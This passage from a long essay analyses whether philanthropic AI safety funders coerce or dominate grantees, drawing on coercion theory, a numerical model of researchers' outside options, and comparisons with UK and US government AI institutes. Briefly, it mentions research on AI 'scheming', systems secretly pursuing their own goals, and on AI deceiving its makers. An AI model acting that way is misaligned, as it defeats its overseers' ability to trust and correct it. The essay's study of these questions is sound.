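| Nozick's moral baseline | Offer, unless the funder owes her a grant | Offer, unless the funder owes her a renewal |
| Frankfurt's subtraction baseline | Offer | Offer, if one subtracts only the renewal |
| Frankfurt's "in his power" conditions | Threat, if she is dependent and the price is improper | The same, but dependence is more likely |
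| Wertheimer's test | Not coercive, even if she is desperate | Coercive, if the funder owes her renewal and she has no reasonable alternative |

The grantee's expectation matters on the predictive baseline because it was probably correct, but it also matters morally because she acted on it. She hired people and perhaps turned down a lectureship, so losing the money now may leave her worse off than if she had never received it. A funder that encouraged those choices is partly responsible for any resulting harm.

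This means that a funder who reliably renews good work can threaten its grantees more effectively than one who renews at random. Funders could reduce this threat without becoming less reliable by being honest about the chances of renewal and guaranteeing a final year of salaries whatever the grantee has published. A grantee might still lose a renewal she expected, but with a year to look for other money she would be much more likely to have a reasonable choice.

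### The non-worseness claim

An offer can be wrong even if it threatens nobody. Kiener's *Coercion* describes the view that a proposal is illegitimate if it ties a permissible act to a demand that has no proper connection with it. For example, people may report crimes to the police, but they may not threaten to report someone unless he joins a clinical trial. Similarly, a funder may turn down an application or insist on sound methods, but it shouldn't use its power over grants to control what people say about the donor's wealth. This objection applies whether the person is applying for a grant or already has one.

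Defenders of the clause can reply with the non-worseness claim from the literature on exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines this roughly as the claim that if A has a right not to deal with B at all, then dealing with B can't be worse than not dealing with B, so long as both benefit, both consent and the deal has no bad effects on anyone else.

The strongest argument for using "no funding" as the baseline is that the funder could have kept its money or spent it on malaria nets, and nobody would have accused it of wronging the applicant. Instead it offers her a salary and the freedom to study anything except one topic, and she gladly accepts. It seems strange to blame the funder more than the millions of people who have given her nothing.

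Most philosophers who write about exploitation are nevertheless sceptical of the nonworseness claim. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, notes that even Wertheimer, who formulated it, rejected it. Faraci imagines an owner who could easily pay her employee more but pays him too little to live on. The job is still his best option. Faraci argues that the owner is taking an unfair share of what they produce together, and that the employee's gain doesn't make the division fair.

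Zwolinski, who defends the non-worseness claim, thinks it unfair to burden someone with extra duties just because she chose to help. Faraci agrees that it would be bizarre to say that anyone who gives to charity must give at least 10% of their income. But a duty to share fairly is different because it only arises once two people have gains to share.

Faraci's argument doesn't fit most grants very well, because donors don't usually profit from the research. It fits the silence clause better, because the donor gets something of private value in exchange for money that was supposed to serve the public.

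Joe Horton's puzzle about giving is a closer match. He imagines that you could save two children from a collapsing building, but only by losing both your arms. You may refuse, but if you make the sacrifice and could save both, it seems wrong to save only one. Muñoz's *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* proposes a single answer to this puzzle and the one about exploitation. The funder, too, may be free to give nothing, but once it has decided to pay for the research, it needs a good reason to attach the clause. The funder could easily provide the same grant without the clause, so asking for that grant doesn't commit the nirvana fallacy.

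Faraci also separates what the owner should do from what everyone else should do. The owner can choose to pay fairly. Outsiders in his example have no right to force her to, so they can only leave the deal alone or wreck it, which would leave the employee with nothing. She may therefore be acting wrongly even though they shouldn't stop her. Similarly, the funder should compare its clause with an unconditional grant, while a critic who can only shame the researcher into refusing should compare it with no grant at all. Their baselines can differ without contradiction because they have different options.

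Another reply is that the definition covers only deals that don't harm anyone else. Governments, journalists and other researchers aren't parties to the grant, but they rely on AI safety researchers to tell them about dangers. Under the silence clause, the researcher accepts money to withhold information that may be valuable to them, and she can consent only on her own behalf.

A defender of the clause could answer that without the grant the researcher might have left the field and written nothing about the donor's investments, so the public has lost nothing. That may be true of the applicant, but it is less convincing for the grantee, who has five years of expertise and might well have published her criticism from another job. Secret clauses also mislead people, who may take an expert's silence to mean that she found no problems. Publishing the clause would reduce that harm, but people still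 wouldn't know what she had left out.

A deal that is good for one researcher may be bad for researchers as a group. Gauthier reports Wertheimer's view that employers may not demand sex in exchange for a job, partly because if no employer could make such demands, employers would still need workers and would hire them on better terms. Gauthier goes further and argues that some deals that help one desperate person worsen the options of others in her position. For grants, it matters a lot whether the funder would still pay without the clause. A funder with a large budget and few good applicants probably would, so researchers would benefit if they all refused to sign. A donor who cares more about his reputation than about AI safety might withdraw the money.

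### Pettit and unchecked power

Nozick's account requires someone to communicate a demand, so it doesn't cover researchers who censor themselves without receiving one.

Some philosophers think the comparison with a baseline distracts from what matters. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* argues that Nozick's conditions take too little account of the coercer's power, since a child with a water pistol could meet the ones that apply to the coercer just as a man with a real gun could. Joan McGregor, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly argues that coercion in markets consists in using greater bargaining power over someone who depends on you and whom you could seriously harm.

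Philip Pettit objects to the power even if nobody uses it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning nothing forces him to take her interests and opinions into account. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never interfere, but the slave still lives at his mercy and has good reason to flatter him and watch his moods. Grantees who change their strategy after three sentences of feedback may be doing something similar.

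It isn't obvious that withholding a grant counts as interference. Pettit says that interference makes someone's choices worse, which excludes bribes and rewards. But he adds that a pharmacist who charges an extortionate price for urgently needed medicine does interfere, because the patient could expect to buy it on normal terms. So Pettit also needs a baseline for judging whether a choice has been made worse. A dominant funder doesn't dominate everyone who wants its money, and turning down a stranger usually isn't interference. Its power over an existing grantee is more worrying, because she relies on renewal and the funder can refuse it over something she wrote.

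Pettit's account therefore doesn't condemn a funder just for being large. Even a very arbitrary funder has little power over a grantee who can quickly replace its money. A dominant funder could also limit its power by committing money for several years, publishing its grounds for refusal, and letting grantees appeal to people whom the donor can't overrule. Promising to treat grantees well isn't enough, and neither is disclosing what the donor won't fund, because he could still change his mind. On the public evidence, Good Ventures probably did dominate the grantees who had no other source of funding, even if it treated them well.

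Moskovitz could object that an appeals panel would give other people control over his money. This is a drawback, and a reason to prefer a field with many funders, where grantees could leave a funder and each donor could keep his discretion.

Employers can fail Pettit's test for the same reasons. In *Freedom in the Market* (2006), he suggests that a well-functioning labour market protects workers because they can leave an employer who mistreats them. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Private Government* (2017), compares this argument to saying that Mussolini wasn't a dictator because Italians could emigrate. An AI company that can fire a researcher for criticising it has much the same power as a funder, unless her contract or the law protects her or she can easily find similar work.

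States have far more power than any foundation, but Pettit thinks they don't dominate citizens who control them through elections, courts and other ways of contesting decisions. A public research agency could pass his test if it had to give reasons for its decisions and an independent body could reverse them, but not if a minister could cancel a grant overnight because of an embarrassing report.

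Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue against Pettit that unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. If they are right, a funder with a long record of renewing its critics' grants is much less of a problem than Pettit thinks. But a new grantee may not know that record, or may doubt that it will continue, and she may censor herself anyway. Pettit has the better case for written protections, but Carter and Kramer give critics a good reason to find out how often funders punish people before calling the situation serious.

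## How a researcher's next-best option limits what a funder can demand

On Pettit's account, a funder has little power over a grantee who can easily replace its money. So a researcher's alternatives give critics something to compare the grant with, and also partly determine how much pressure the funder can apply.

Let G be the value to a researcher of a grant with no conditions. It covers everything she cares about, including pay, interesting work, freedom to speak and the good she expects to do. If the funder makes a demand that costs her D, she should accept only if G − D is more than the value of her next-best option, meaning the best position she could really obtain without the grant. The ceiling on pressure, the most a funder could demand before she would do better to leave, is therefore

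ceiling = G − next-best option.

She usually can't be sure what she would get elsewhere. Let p be her chance of getting the alternative, A its value, and N the value of having neither the alternative nor the grant. Then

next-best option = p × A + (1 − p) × N.

As an invented example, suppose a researcher values the grant at 100, another job at 80, and having neither at 20. If she has a 25% chance of getting the job, her next-best option is worth 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35, so the most the funder can demand is 100 − 35 = 65. If her chance is 75%, her next-best option is worth 65 and the most the funder can demand is 35. The funder can demand almost twice as much in the first case, although the grant is the same.

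Jobs and grants also take time to find. If she would spend months living on savings while her research stalls, that cost comes off the next-best option. Here is the effect of a waiting cost of 15:

| Chance of the job | Cost of waiting | Next-best option | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 35 | 65 |
| 75% | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| 25% | 15 | 20 | 80 |
| 75% | 15 | 50 | 50 |

If she has a 25% chance of getting the job and has to wait, looking for it is worth no more than the 20 she would have if she gave up immediately. In general, looking is worthwhile only if the loss from waiting is less than p × (A − N).

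When she probably won't get the other job, making unemployment less painful (raising N) lowers the ceiling on the funder's demands more than making the job better (raising A). At a 25% chance of getting the job and with no wait, raising N by 20 cuts the ceiling by 15, while raising A by 20 cuts it by only 5. At a 75% chance, the two effects are reversed. Savings or a generous final payment are therefore most useful to people with poor prospects elsewhere.

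### Why "better than the alternatives" proves little

A researcher will turn down a grant if its conditions make it worse than their next-best option. The most a funder can demand therefore depends on how much better than that option the grant would be with no conditions attached. When a researcher's alternatives are poor, the funder can demand more, and it also looks better by comparison.

Suppose the researcher has a 25% chance of the job, and the funder's demands reduce the grant's value to her from 100 to 40. She accepts because she could expect only 35 elsewhere, and the funder can truthfully say that the grant leaves her better off. If her chance of the job rose to 75%, she could expect 65 elsewhere and would reject the same terms. To keep her, the funder would have to ease its demands until they reduced the grant's value by less than 35, even if it were no kinder than before.

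A researcher's acceptance of a grant shows only that the funder's pressure is below the level at which she would choose her next-best option, or that she believes it is. To find out how much pressure there is, one has to ask what she would have studied and said with the same money and no conditions.

A low ceiling doesn't rule out harmful demands either, because it reflects only the burden on the researcher, not the harm to everyone else. The burden of the silence clause about a donor's AI investments might be 70 for someone who studies conflicts of interest, but only 10 for someone who studies the inner workings of models and never meant to write about donors. The second researcher would sign it under any of the ceilings in the table.

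### Why pressure may be lower than the ceiling

Most funders probably don't demand everything they could get. Some want independent research and would see no point in paying for agreement. Others worry about their reputation, but this only deters demands that outsiders would hear about.

A funder's own next-best option is the best applicant it turned down. If that applicant is much weaker, the funder loses a lot when a good researcher leaves, so she can bargain. Pushing her too far from her expertise could also make the work worse, which matters to a funder that cares about results. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work across millions of papers and patents, and found that the impact of new research fell steeply with distance, an effect they call the "pivot penalty".

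But researchers may comply with wishes that a funder never expressed and perhaps doesn't have. Suppose a grantee thinks there is a one in five chance that publishing a critical article would lose her the next grant. Ignoring waiting costs, losing the grant would set her back 65 if she has poor alternatives and 35 if she has good ones, so her expected loss from publishing is 13 or 7. She will publish only if publishing is worth more than that to her. The funder might welcome the article, but the grantee is acting on her own guess. Similarly, if she thinks her chance of another job is 25% when it is 75%, she will behave as if the ceiling were 65.

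Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, wrote in July 2026 that he had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This shows that grantees try to guess their funder's views. It is weaker evidence that they fear the funder, because any careful organisation that depends on one funder would do the same.

### Leaving or objecting

A grantee who dislikes a demand can leave, or stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice. In a 1980 follow-up article with the same title as his 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman admits that the book too readily assumed that leaving is free unless people feel loyal. He gives the example of a firm that has spent time and money teaching a supplier to make a specialised part. Both would lose by parting, so they have more reason to talk when there is friction.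 A funder and a team it has worked with for years may be in a similar position.

Hirschman also argued that people with "nowhere to exit to" use their voice with special energy, and that this can make them powerful. His example was the US Democrats' nomination of George McGovern for president in 1972. According to a standard model of elections, the members furthest from the centre should have had little influence, since they had no other party to turn to.

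Grantees seem unlikely to behave like those party members. If they did, the people with the worst alternatives would push back hardest, and the ceiling would be misleading. Party members can vote on who leads them, while a grantee has no vote in a foundation and may lose her salary for objecting. A large foundation also depends on a small grantee much less than the firm depends on its supplier. A grantee with nowhere else to go has more reason to object, but she also risks more by objecting.

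When a researcher keeps quiet, her funder loses information. Hirschman thought voice was especially valuable where neither side knows how to do the job, as with day care, which parents wanted before anyone knew how to provide it well. Providers learn far more from a complaint than from a silent departure. AI safety has the same problem, since nobody yet knows which research will keep advanced AI under control. So Rowe's worry that dominant funders hear too little bad news matters even to someone who doesn't care about grantees' freedom.

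Some people will object anyway. Hirschman noticed that people can find protest rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake. A researcher who thinks AI could kill billions of people may be willing to give up a lot to speak out. But she could also conclude from the same belief that keeping her project going matters more than arguing with its donor.

Exit also puts no pressure on anyone to improve if all the options share the same fault. Hirschman described dissatisfied customers switching back and forth between equally bad suppliers, each of which gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. In the model, suppose the researcher's alternative is a second funder's grant, worth 80, with the same silence clause. She can then avoid the clause only by having neither grant, which is worth 20. The ceiling on that demand is therefore 100 − 20 = 80, however likely the second funder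 is to support her.

### Would more large funders help?

Lewars wants several funders the size of Coefficient Giving, and would prefer two of them to one twice as big. He compares the current situation to monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer. In the textbook case, the buyer is an employer that uses its position to pay people less. A charitable funder has less reason to do that, but it could use the same power to influence what people work on and say.

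He argues that counting funders is a poor way to measure concentration. He asks instead whether a grantee that lost its main funder could get most of its budget from another, and he thinks the answer is often no across all the causes Coefficient supports. He also says Coefficient gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost anyone else, which fits the estimates for 2025 but not those for 2026.

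This is a good test because it looks at what the grantee could do next. But p depends on whether another funder would want to take over, as well as whether it could. The OpenAI Foundation could afford to support almost any group that evaluates AI models, but it might not replace the budget of one that had just embarrassed OpenAI. The test is also much harder for an organisation with fifty staff to pass than for one person who needs a salary, so an organisation can be unable to replace its funder even when most of its employees could find other jobs.

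Lewars concedes strong arguments against him. New foundations would probably poach experienced grantmakers from existing ones, and at first they would make worse grants. Funders might also pay for the same thing twice, or spend time making sure they don't. If the new foundations hired people with the same views as the old ones, they might add little diversity and so give little protection to a grantee whose views the existing funders dislike, for the same reason that the second funder with the silence clause gives little.

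Lewars is most concerned about the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs support from only the most optimistic of them. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, and they judge independently. The project's chance of support is 5% with one funder, about 23% with five, and about 54% with fifteen. Lewars expects fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size, which he considers much safer than hundreds. On these figures, though, going from five funders to fifteen already more than doubles the risk.

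Having more funders also helps good projects that are unpopular. If a researcher whom Coefficient has dropped has a 20% chance with each of five other funders, she has about a 67% chance of getting support from at least one. But it is hard to add funders for researchers like her without also making bad projects more likely to be funded.

Lewars replies that a lone funder can also make harmful grants, with no peer to dissuade it, and that a handful of funders who share their opinions are hardly acting unilaterally. This is a reasonable answer to the unilateralist's curse, but it weakens his case on pressure. If funders share their opinions of grantees, a researcher who falls out with one of them may have a lower chance of funding from all the others. Funders could reduce this problem by warning each other about dangerous projects but not about researchers who are difficult or critical. As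 Lewars points out, he also runs an advisory business and a small fund that might gain from his proposal.

### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

All the numbers in the model are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the ceiling for AI safety researchers. Medicine has better evidence on how much it costs to change what scientists study. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sets aside some money for research on topics it chooses. Scientists can apply for that money or enter open competitions, where they can propose almost any medical idea.

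Myers paired these targeted calls with roughly 140,000 scientists who might have applied, which gave 20.2 million pairs. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. An algorithm scored how closely each call matched the scientist's earlier papers, and Myers estimated how the chance of applying changed with this similarity and the money on offer. Larger sums also attract more rivals, so he estimated how much competition each scientist would expect. Otherwise, he would have greatly underestimated the effect of money.

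Similarity mattered far more than money. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). The NIH would have to quadruple expected funding to move a scientist by one standard deviation in similarity. The abstract of an early version of the study, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year.

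One standard deviation isn't very far. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and to a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. In the 2024 slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected money changes similarity by about 1%.

This suggests that funders can't cheaply redirect established scientists, but the same may not be true in AI safety. Myers's scientists could always apply to the open competitions instead, and he treated the value of doing so as fixed, so he estimated what it costs to attract people who have a decent alternative. They also often need pieces of lab equipment that cost over $100,000 each, while many AI safety researchers could change topic and keep using the same computers. And NIH staff told him that they used targeted calls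 to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may particularly dislike the topics in those gaps.

Researchers seem to change topics more readily when they stand to lose money they already rely on. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) studied US scientists who had collaborated with Chinese colleagues before relations between the countries worsened. Afterwards, these scientists had trouble getting funding and tended to change topics. Those who kept their old topics lost more funding than comparable scientists without such ties, while those who switched did not differ significantly from that comparison group in federal funding. This fits the model, although the scientists chose whether to switch, and those who did may have had better prospects anyway.

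Researchers can also comply with a funder more in their project descriptions than in their research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared the descriptions of health projects funded by the European Union and the NIH with the resulting publications. The funders' strategies had clearly changed the projects they supported, but had a more moderate effect on the published research. A list of AI safety grants might similarly overstate how much a funder has changed researchers' work.

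The evidence on whether such changes last is mixed. Myers found that scientists who won targeted grants stayed on their new course. But a study of Swiss and Norwegian grants, reported in Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape*, concluded that targeted calls don't shift what scientists study in the longer term.

None of these studies measured self-censorship, which is probably much easier to bring about than a change of research topic. A researcher can drop a paragraph about a donor without learning a new field or buying new equipment, so a funder with too little power to make her switch topics might still be able to keep her quiet.

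A funder that wants more work on a topic can also choose researchers who already work on it, which avoids most of the drawbacks of redirecting people. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that moving researchers away from familiar areas could make their work less influential. A researcher's next-best option does not limit this kind of selection, because researchers who already share the funder's preferences give up nothing by following them. A funder could therefore reshape a whole field even if every grantee had an excellent job offer elsewhere.

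## University grants and government institutes as the alternative

People who worry about philanthropic influence often see public money as the better alternative. An AI safety researcher can get it by winning a grant from a research council, usually through a university, or by taking a job at a government institute.

### What research councils offer

This table gives rough terms for one common type of grant from each of three public funders. The success rates are from 2023 to 2025.

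| Funder | Who can apply | Typical size | Success rate | Wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation (NSF), small computing project | Universities and nonprofit research organisations | Up to $600,000 over three years | About a quarter | About six months |
| UK Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, standard grant | Staff of UK universities and approved institutes | Several hundred thousand pounds or more, over about three years | Between a fifth and a third | Six to nine months |
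| European Research Council, Starting Grant | Early-career researchers with a host institution in the EU or an associated country, including the UK | Up to €1.5M over five years | 12% | About eleven months |

Payment comes later still, because the funder and the institution must first sign an agreement. The money is also less secure than it looks, at least in the US, where the NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants in spring 2025.

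All three funders pay institutions, so somebody working alone can't apply directly. A small nonprofit can apply to the NSF, but it would need staff who understand federal accounting rules. Most people outside universities would therefore need to find a university job before they could get public money.

The long wait matters a lot in the model of the next-best option. In the earlier invented example, another position was worth 80 to a researcher, having nothing was worth 20, and waiting meant a loss of 15. A 12% chance of a European grant is worth 0.12 × (80 − 20) = 7.2 to her, which is less than she would lose by waiting, so she shouldn't wait for it. A lecturer who draws a salary in the meantime avoids that loss and may as well apply.

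With three independent applications at 12% each, the first researcher would have about a 32% chance of winning at least one grant. That chance would be worth about 19, so waiting would make sense. But the applications are unlikely to be independent because reviewers have similar tastes, and funders often restrict repeat applications. So public grants probably do little to protect an unemployed researcher from a philanthropic funder's demands, and much more to protect someone who already has a university post.

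None of the three funders asks to approve papers before publication, and all three require researchers to make their papers free to read. Pressure is more likely to come from the reviewers, who are mostly other academics. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the online AI publication Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values or intentions, "very fringe". Transformer's article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, also reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in such research.

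A researcher who wants to study whether AI systems might deceive their makers could propose a project on software reliability to suit a funder's known tastes. Critics say grantees of Coefficient adjust in the same way. The European Research Council has no preferred topics, which helps, but its reviewers still have to find the question worthwhile. Winning support for such work may be getting easier, given that Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, describes safety as a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

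Computing power is another weakness. In July 2025, Britain launched Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol with about 5,400 advanced chips. Academics have to share it, and Transformer estimates that training a leading model that year took more than 100,000 chips. In the US, the NSF runs a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing time and access to commercial models, partly donated by AI companies. These resources are too small for studying how the largest models behave during training, but they are enough for a lot of safety research, and a theorist may need hardly any computing power.

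### The Howard Hughes comparison

Medical research offers a direct comparison between a private funder and a public one. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is an American charity that pays leading biomedical scientists while they stay at their universities. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists it funded with similar scientists who relied on NIH grants.

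The charity appointed people for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and phased out funding for those it dropped. Appointees could change direction whenever they liked. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project, and was hard to renew without early results.

The economists compared how the work of two groups changed after the first group's appointments. The first group was 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and the second was 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The economists weighted the prize winners so that, as a group, their earlier careers resembled those of the investigators.

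The appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by an estimated 96%. Investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their least cited work from before the appointment. Their papers used more novel keywords, moved further from their earlier topics and were cited in a wider range of journals.

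The authors saw the extra flops as a sign that investigators were taking more risks, which would be odd if the charity had merely picked people who were about to succeed. But if total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, flops hardly changed as a share of all papers, which weakens this evidence. The change in topics is better evidence of exploration. The charity's selectors may still have noticed promise that publication records didn't show.

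Private ownership probably had little to do with the result. The most likely causes are long appointments, freedom to change projects and tolerance of early failure, and a public agency can offer all three. The NIH itself started a five-year award for people with bold ideas in 2004. But the charity's scientists also got more money and prestige, and the study can't separate the effects of these from those of the funding terms.

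So an AI safety researcher may have more room to explore on a five-year public European grant than on a one-year philanthropic grant with milestones. The study measured topics and citations, so it can't show which funder she would be more willing to criticise.

### A job at the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside a British government department, created in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In early 2026 it had about 200 staff, roughly half of them technical experts, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), which summarises an interview with Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist. The institute tests models before release, studies how AI could cause catastrophes, advises ministers and funds outside research. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the department's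 annual report.

The British institute's budget is about $80 million a year, judging by an Associated Press comparison with its American counterpart. In October 2026, HM Treasury added £120 million, about two years of spending at that rate (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute still pays less than private companies.

For someone who can get hired, a job at a government institute is a strong alternative to a grant. She would have a salary, colleagues, and access to unreleased models that few nonprofits can get. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls working there his favourite job to date and describes technical research feeding directly into policy. He also thinks government friction has in many ways fallen, because officials gave the institute more freedom as it produced results.

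Irving held one of the most senior posts, so his experience may not be typical. Under ordinary civil service rules, junior staff need permission to publish official work or discuss it with journalists, and they can't publicly campaign against government policy. An AISI researcher who wanted to write an article calling the prime minister's AI policy dangerous would probably have to resign first, while a nonprofit researcher could publish it and stay in their job.

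Staff have much more freedom to criticise their own field. In 2025, researchers mostly from the institute published a paper comparing studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, with research on ape language in the 1970s. They warned that a tight-knit community who expected dangerous AI might read too much into weak evidence. Scheming is a central worry for many philanthropic funders and their grantees, so the paper is a good example of what a public employer can add. However, the paper did the government no harm, so it doesn't show what would happen to one that embarrassed a minister.

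The institute's directors can also address the prime minister in public. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to him on 29 November, and both the institute and Downing Street published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Because the prime minister's own office published it, the letter is weak evidence about how much unwelcome advice staff could publish.

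Ministers can change what the institute does without passing a law. When they renamed it in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who had hoped to study how AI systems treat different groups found that their topic no longer fitted, much as grantees did when Good Ventures stopped funding work on digital minds. Until September 2026 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. This gave the institute's research a route to the top of government, but it also made it harder for the institute to keep its distance from the government of the day.

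Staff at government institutes have employment rights that most grantees lack, so a minister can't easily sack a researcher for an awkward finding. But those rights do much less to protect her ability to keep working on the same topic.

The institute also depends on AI companies for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it has no legal power to make companies share them. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill has some reason to avoid annoying it, whoever pays the evaluator's staff. No public evidence shows that this has softened AISI's findings, but a researcher who moved there to escape outside pressure would face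 pressure from a new source.

### The US centre

The American counterpart is currently a far worse alternative. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its annual allocation at $10 million. That is a sixteenth of Coefficient's largest AI safety grant.

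America's AI safety agency hasn't had a stable leader either. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the agency's parent institute has been acting director since.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. For a scientist, this may be worse than any condition Coefficient is known to attach to a grant. Scientists can't build a reputation on unpublished work or use it to warn anyone, and they will find it harder to get their next job.

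The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House has been taking more control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people think the change could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings to please the technology industry.

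Two former officials told the Associated Press about the new arrangement, but only anonymously, to protect current staff from repercussions. Their caution, even after leaving, resembles the chilling effect critics fear among philanthropic grantees.

In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A legal mandate would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but wouldn't by itself give staff the right to publish.

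Anyone who says that a researcher could always work for the government therefore has to specify which government. A British researcher with the right skills might lose little by leaving a grant for a job at AISI, if she can accept civil service rules. For an American who can't move abroad, the alternative is a small centre with frozen publications, and she would probably tolerate a lot of pressure from a philanthropic funder before choosing it.

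### Public programmes with private money

Philanthropies or companies partly fund some public grants. In 2023 the NSF awarded $10.9 million through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A professor who applied to avoid Moskovitz's money would have ended up with some of it anyway. But NSF reviewers would have judged her proposal, so she wouldn't have needed to wonder what Moskovitz thought of her.

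AISI's Alignment Project is the most relevant British scheme. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million to researchers worldwide, with money from governments, companies including Anthropic, investors and philanthropists. Irving wrote that his team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries and considered about 100 of them very promising, but needed another £13–17 million to fund them. Even with that money, only about one applicant in eight would have succeeded.

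He appealed to outside donors to fill the gap, and the project eventually reached about £30 million. Public officials chose the work, then needed private money to pay for more of it. Donors therefore have some power over how much research happens but less over which research is funded. This protects applicants more than it might seem to, because a donor who dislikes one of them would have to withdraw from the whole scheme or pressure the officials.

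AISI's grant scheme may not last. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI against becoming a research funder because they think it should concentrate on what only it can do. If ministers followed this advice, academics would lose one of the few public grants designed for alignment.

Companies also contribute in kind. The Treasury's October package includes a £100 million public laboratory for AI and biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits are less flexible than cash and encourage scientists to build their work around the donors' products. If the companies could withdraw them, a scientist who found a dangerous flaw in one of those products might have to consider whether her laboratory could replace the credits.

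People who run public funders can have conflicts of interest too. Matt Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky research, including work on AI safety. In 2026 he took a senior lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain as chair. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked ministers what safeguards were in place.

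A private foundation could have a similar conflict without having to explain it to anyone. Onwurah could demand answers by a deadline and say she intended to publish them. This scrutiny is an advantage of public money, but it helps a grantee only if someone in Parliament notices the problem and pursues it.

### From AISI to Resolution

Irving has held most of the kinds of jobs compared here. He worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed to join AISI in December 2023, started there in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. In 2026 he left to run Resolution, a new nonprofit that launched in June under the name Sequent.

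In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest for AI safety so far. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and Resolution's computing needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only initial funder.

Irving's departure isn't evidence that civil service rules had become intolerable. He gave family reasons for leaving and wanted to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He also kept an advisory role at AISI, praised it warmly and encouraged others to apply for his job.

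Resolution's case is much better evidence about scale and speed. Coefficient confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation, while a decision on a European Starting Grant takes about eleven months. The $160 million would pay for more than 260 of the NSF's small computing projects, or about two years of AISI's whole budget. No ordinary research council grant could have paid for Resolution's plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, working together on several approaches that might each fail.

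Its topics are also unusually broad. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes a group that will look for new theory about how minds work, in the spirit of earlier research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An academic panel might well have rejected this as too speculative. Coefficient's grant has therefore widened the range of work these researchers can do, whatever other effects the funder has on them.

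Irving can probably resist pressure better than almost anyone else in the field. AISI and several AI companies would presumably be glad to employ him, so Coefficient could demand little of him personally. Resolution as an organisation is more vulnerable to pressure, because once it has hired dozens of people at salaries well above nonprofit and academic norms, few funders could replace Coefficient. Resolution plans to raise money from a mix of sources, but only after it has shown some success.

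At its launch, Resolution gave two reasons for wanting to be independent, both concerning AI companies. It thought the companies' safety teams had settled on too few approaches. It also wrote, "We might need to yell," meaning that it could raise the alarm more easily from outside a company if it found only obstacles to making superhuman AI safe.

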